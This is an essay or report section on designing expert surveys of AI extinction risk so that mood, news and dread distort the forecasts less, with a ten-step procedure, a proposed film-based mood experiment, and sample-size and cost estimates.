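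Waiting sometimes reduces the effect of an emotion on judgment. In one study that the review cites, anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after ten minutes. An organizer could put ten minutes of factual questions before any question about catastrophe. But Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may influence unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood, when the person no longer connects it with its cause. A short delay could therefore increase anger's influence on some respondents.

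A survey could also ask experts to consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read conflicting studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction largely removed their bias. An AI expert who is alarmed because a model failed a safety test could ask how much she would have trusted the test if the model had passed. Because this question applies equally to hopeful and fearful experts, it is a better choice for an AI survey than a reminder about gloomy moods.

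Base rates are harder to use. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend asking for the base rate separately from the strength of the new evidence. This works well when experts agree on the base rate, which is why SaferAI's cyber studies start from the harm criminals do without AI. But much of the disagreement about extinction is over which base rate to use, as it was between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

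Organizers can still ask about evidence separately. After a widely reported incident, they could ask each expert how likely such an incident was if AI is heading for catastrophe, and how likely if it isn't. The ratio of the first answer to the second is the factor by which the incident should have multiplied her odds of catastrophe. If her odds have changed by much more than that, the organizers can ask why. She may have a good reason, such as something else she learned that week.

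Some experimental evidence supports asking respondents for their reasons. In a 1998 study by Lerner and colleagues, unrelated anger had less effect on the punishments people chose when they expected to justify their decisions to an expert audience. *Emotions and Decision Making* notes that these people felt just as angry as the others but paid more attention to the facts of the case. Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability helps mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. If respondents believe that the organizers are worried about AI, having to give reasons might just encourage them to sound worried.

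Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP already collects written reasons for forecasts, with experts averaging 92 words, and gives prizes for the best explanations. They haven't compared these forecasts with forecasts that experts gave without having to explain them.

The evidence for forecasting training is stronger. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each year of a four-year geopolitical tournament. The training taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates and avoid common biases, but Chang and colleagues did not determine which parts helped. According to the later analysis by Satopää's team, the training mostly made forecasts less erratic. That could reduce the effect of a passing mood, but there is no reason to expect it to remove long-standing dread.

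### A survey in ten steps

No remedy for individual respondents is dependable, so organizers should also design the survey to reduce the influence of feelings, or at least to make that influence detectable. The table gives one possible procedure. "Tested" means that researchers have compared results with and without the step, or between versions of it. None of the tests on AI forecasts measured whether a step reduces the effect of mood or dread.

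| Step | What the organizers do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send an invitation that doesn't mention danger | Partly tested on AI forecasts (logos and response rates) |
| 2 | Give each expert a random date within a 12-week period | Untested |
| 3 | Begin with concrete near-term questions, including seeds | Tested elsewhere |
| 4 | Randomize question order and answer format | Format tested on AI forecasts |
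| 5 | Collect private estimates with reasons | Tested elsewhere |
| 6 | Ask briefly about mood and recent news | Untested |
| 7 | Hold a discussion | Tested on AI forecasts, with little change in estimates |
| 8 | Collect second private estimates | Tested elsewhere, and used in small AI panels |
| 9 | Repeat the main questions some weeks later | Tested elsewhere |
| 10 | Combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance | Rules compared on AI forecasts, but choosing one in advance untested |

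ESPAI's invitation, which mentioned only the future of AI progress, is a good model for step 1. The random dates in step 2 keep a single frightening week from influencing everyone's answers. They also make people who answer before a surprise event comparable with those who answer after it, which was not true of the survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3. Some experts will put off answering, and those who wait until after dramatic news may differ from those who don't, so organizers should compare people by their assigned date rather than their reply date.

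In step 3, the near-term questions should be specific enough for anyone to check later. They give respondents practice with probabilities, and organizers can use the seed questions among them to identify respondents whose ranges are too narrow, but not those who are frightened of extinction. Organizers should avoid opening with several alarming subjects, such as AI-assisted crime, because those would bring bad examples to mind just before the main question.

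Randomizing order and format lets organizers measure the effects of both, though it doesn't remove them. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts timelines by 10 to 15 years, about as much as ESPAI's forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved after ChatGPT. If organizers changed the format between two rounds, they could easily mistake the resulting shift for a change of opinion.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt prefer to give experts fixed values and ask for probabilities, rather than the reverse, because experiments in other fields found less overconfidence that way. A timelines survey would then ask for the chance of human-level AI by fixed years. This may make experts' ranges less overconfident, but it also produced later dates in ESPAI, and many AI forecasts have already predicted progress later than it happened. Until it is known which format is more accurate for AI, organizers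 should keep using both. For questions about catastrophe, they should give the 1-in-X format to a random part of the sample.

Before giving a number in step 5, each expert should write down the best reason she can think of for a higher estimate and the best reason for a lower one. This combines giving reasons with considering the opposite. The organizers should tell her in advance that people with a range of views will read what she writes.

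It is hard to decide where to put the mood questions in step 6. Asking them before the forecasts may remind people that their mood has a cause, which would itself reduce the mood's influence on their answers, or it may make a vague unease more noticeable. If the questions come afterwards, the forecasts may already have changed the mood, since writing down a 30% chance of extinction can upset people. The best compromise is probably to ask most people after their first estimates and a randomly chosen tenth beforehand, which would show whether placement matters. Two ratings, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from tense to calm, would take less than a minute.

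Organizers could measure news exposure by showing experts a few recent headlines and asking which ones they had seen. Including one invented headline would help identify people who tick everything. The list must come after the first estimates, because reading it first would make incidents easier to recall.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a useful procedure for group discussion from a study of nuclear power plants. The experts discussed their approaches, but not their probabilities, before each gave an individual estimate. They then saw the results, discussed their disagreements and could revise. The analysts averaged the final distributions without requiring the experts to agree. An AI panel could likewise exchange reasons before anyone sees a number, so that unsure experts can consider the arguments before they are able to follow the majority.

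The repeat in step 9 shows how much of each answer was temporary. The organizers shouldn't show experts their earlier numbers, and they should ask what important evidence has appeared since the first survey. Starting in its second year, LEAP plans to return to earlier questions. This will reveal longer-term changes of mind, but the gap is too long for measuring moods.

Finally, the organizers should publish their rule for combining answers before they see any, so that nobody can choose the rule that gives the most alarming or reassuring figure. The median and the middle half of answers would be a sensible default. The rule must also cover answers of 0%, which have no log-odds. Replacing them with 0.1% gives log-odds of −6.9, while replacing them with 0.001% gives −11.5, and that difference is large enough to change an experiment's results.

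### News and moods need different tests

Randomizing survey dates measures a different effect from randomizing mood. If a serious AI incident happens halfway through the 12 weeks, random dates allow a fair estimate of how much experts' answers changed around the incident. That change would reflect what they learned, how frightened they were, what their colleagues said and any other news from the same weeks. Researchers would have the total effect of a real event on real forecasts, but they couldn't tell how much of it was a mistake.

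Organizers could randomly choose half the experts and make them slightly anxious with something unrelated to AI. Any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts would be distortion. But this experiment can't show how much anxiety real AI news causes, or how strongly fear of AI itself affects forecasts.

A study of events also depends on luck, because nothing dramatic may happen while it runs. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally wanted AI risk models to be updated when substantive new evidence appeared, not only on a fixed schedule. That makes sense for keeping a model current, but surveying experts only after incidents would measure opinion when alarm was highest and leave nothing to compare it with. Organizers could add a round after an incident as long as the random schedule continues.

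In the mood experiment, each expert could make some near-term forecasts and then watch a three-minute film, which the organizers present as a separate task. Half see a climber without a rope on a high cliff, and the others see a calm film about the geology of the same cliff. Everyone then estimates the chance of human extinction from AI. At the end, they rate how tense the film made them feel, learn the purpose of the experiment and can withdraw their answers. The organizers should state on the consent form that some material may be unpleasant.

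The analysis has to allow for an effect in either direction. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a study in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives higher, but their own housing lower, than people in an unpleasant room did, apparently because the pleasant room made their housing look poor by comparison. Similarly, an expert who has just watched a man hang from a cliff might find AI less frightening than before.

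### How many experts would it take?

Suppose experts' answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. For a group centered on 5%, this means that about two-thirds of answers lie between 0.7% and 28%, which is a plausible spread for AI risk. Suppose also that the organizers want to detect a shift of 0.4, which would raise 5% to about 7.3%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number needed in each group is

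n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.4² ≈ 392,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the unrounded values give 392. The two groups together need about 784 experts.

LEAP had 339 experts in total across its first three surveys, fewer than one of these groups. ESPAI is large enough. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered its main extinction question, and splitting them in half would let the organizers detect a shift of about 0.31.

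Even a measured effect of zero would be useful. With 392 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.28 in log-odds, so the film would be unlikely to have raised the odds by more than about a third, for example from a probability of 5% to 6.5%. This result would not rule out a larger effect from fear of AI itself.

Repeated measures can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Most of the spread in experts' answers comes from lasting differences of opinion, which have nothing to do with the film. If everyone also answers the questions some weeks before the experiment, the analysis can adjust for those differences. The number of participants needed is then multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between participants' first and second answers.

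The organizers could also show every expert both films, a few weeks apart and in random order, and compare each expert's two answers. This would require about 392 × (1 − r) experts in total, where r is the correlation between an expert's two answers.

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Total needed with an earlier answer | Total needed if everyone sees both films |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 588 | 196 |
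| 0.7 | 400 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 40 |

In the Australian survey that Simonsohn discusses, lasting differences between people accounted for 50% of the variation in life satisfaction, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.5 between a person's repeated answers. Experts' views on extinction are probably more stable, given how little four months of debate changed them in the XPT. But a high correlation can be misleading, because an expert who remembers typing 5% may type it again to be consistent, which would hide an effect of mood that was present the first time. Experts who see both films can also guess the purpose more easily. Collecting an earlier answer and then showing each expert only one film is safer.

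Testing a remedy takes far more people than testing for the problem. Suppose the organizers want to test whether a reminder about mood removes a shift of 0.4. They need four groups, with each film shown both with and without the reminder, so that they can compare the difference between films when the reminder is given with the difference when it isn't. This takes about 3,140 people if the reminder removes the whole effect, and about 12,600 if it removes half. Using participants' earlier answers would reduce the 3,140 to about 600 if those answers had a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones. It would therefore be sensible to check whether mood affects AI forecasts at all before testing ways to prevent the effect.

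### What would count as success?

A survey procedure succeeds if it makes experts' answers respond less to irrelevant factors without changing how much they respond to relevant ones. Lower risk estimates alone don't show success, because if experts are too relaxed about AI, a better procedure should raise their estimates.

The experiment can measure the effects of both the films and real evidence by giving half of each film group a dry summary of a safety test that few experts have seen. The other half would read an equally long summary about something unrelated. Because the organizers assign the films and summaries independently, they can estimate the average effect of each from the same 784 people.

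Suppose that, under the usual procedure, the frightening film multiplies experts' odds by 1.5 and the safety test doubles them. A new procedure has worked if it reduces the film's multiplier to 1.1 and leaves the safety test's at 2, even if the median rises from 5% to 6%. If it reduces both multipliers to 1.1, it has only made experts less responsive in general. A comparison using only the film could not distinguish these two results.

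Nobody knows how much a safety test result should change an estimate of extinction risk, so organizers can only check whether experts respond to such evidence as strongly under one survey procedure as under another. Near-term questions allow a stricter check. Organizers could show some experts a real but unpublished benchmark result and see whether it makes their forecasts of the year-end score more accurate. They could also apply the test for excess movement to a long series of forecasts.

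This standard counts against some ways of calming people. *Emotions and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Israelis learned to reappraise events, or think about them in a way that arouses less emotion. The training made them more supportive of conciliatory policies toward Palestinians, and the effect was still present five months later. Similar training might keep AI experts calmer for just as long. But if it taught them to see every failed safety test as a routine setback, it would also weaken their response to evidence.

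### Emotion as information

Paul Slovic, whose research did much to establish the affect heuristic, argues with his colleagues in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* that rational decisions need both analysis and feeling, partly because numbers mean little to people who feel nothing about them. In his 1987 review, he wrote that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error, because the public cares about things that expected deaths don't measure, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it threatens future generations.

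The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear help people see what is morally important about a technology, including who bears its risks and whether they agreed to them. If she is right, an engineer who feels nothing about a risk to millions of people is missing something morally important about it, and a survey designed to filter out emotion could lose part of what makes expert judgment valuable.

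Most of this argument concerns whether a risk is acceptable, not how probable it is. Indignation that a few companies are taking risks on everyone's behalf may be justified, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is more likely. A survey can let experts express it by including separate questions about how bad the outcome would be, how worried they are, and what governments should do. These questions might also improve the probability estimates, since an expert who can express her alarm elsewhere has less reason to answer 10% when she believes 1%. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI experts.

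The reply is weaker when a feeling is a reaction to evidence that the expert can't yet put into words. A tester who has spent months with a model may feel uneasy about its behavior before she can say why. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that such intuitions can be trusted when the environment is regular and people have had enough feedback to learn from it. A tester gets feedback about model failures nearly every week, so her unease should be given some weight when she forecasts next month's failures. The same argument doesn't support relying on her unease to forecast human extinction, because nobody has had feedback about that.

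Lerner and colleagues describe emotions as sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial to decisions, and the procedure allows for both. Respondents are asked to disregard feelings that clearly come from something else, such as a film or a bad morning, and to examine and explain their fear of AI as well as they can. They may still let that fear influence their answers if they think it is informative. This fits Schwarz and Clore's theory, in which people set a feeling aside only when it seems irrelevant.

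### The cost in time and people

The full procedure would take each expert about 2.8 hours, or 3.8 hours with an hour of forecasting training, which is a lot to ask of busy people. This assumes that the survey and its repeat each take 44 minutes, as a LEAP survey typically does, and that discussion and second estimates add 80 minutes. With training, 400 experts would spend about 1,500 hours in total. LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey, or about $227 an hour at the median pace. At that rate, the payments alone would come to about $345,000. Adding the film experiment to a survey like ESPAI would take each person only about five more minutes.

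The main limit may be a shortage of qualified people rather than money. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both a risk area, such as biological weapons, and how AI systems work in practice. Structured elicitation also needs an experienced facilitator. If these experts tire of one long study, they may decline the next.

Some experts will leave partway through. The number completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second, and by 4% between the second and third. If LEAP's 339 experts all began the film experiment and 23% left before seeing a film, 261 would remain, or about 130 in each group. If each expert answered only once, the organizers could reliably detect only a shift that doubled the odds. To detect a shift of 0.4 in log-odds, they would also need earlier answers from the same experts that had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the later ones.

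Dropout does more harm when it differs between groups. If anxious people stop answering after the climbing film but not after the geology film, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, and the frightening film could seem to make experts calmer. The organizers should report how many people dropped out after each film and, where possible, still ask them for their main estimate.

A longer procedure can also change who takes part. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting for these and other differences barely changed LEAP's results, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, worried people may be more willing to give up four hours.

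Organizers could reduce the burden by using the quick steps for everyone and the time-consuming ones for a random subset. Everyone would get a neutral invitation, a random date, randomized formats and two questions about mood. Perhaps one in five would also get training, discussion and a repeat survey. Because the subset would be random, organizers could compare the two groups' accuracy on near-term questions to judge whether the extra hours were worthwhile.
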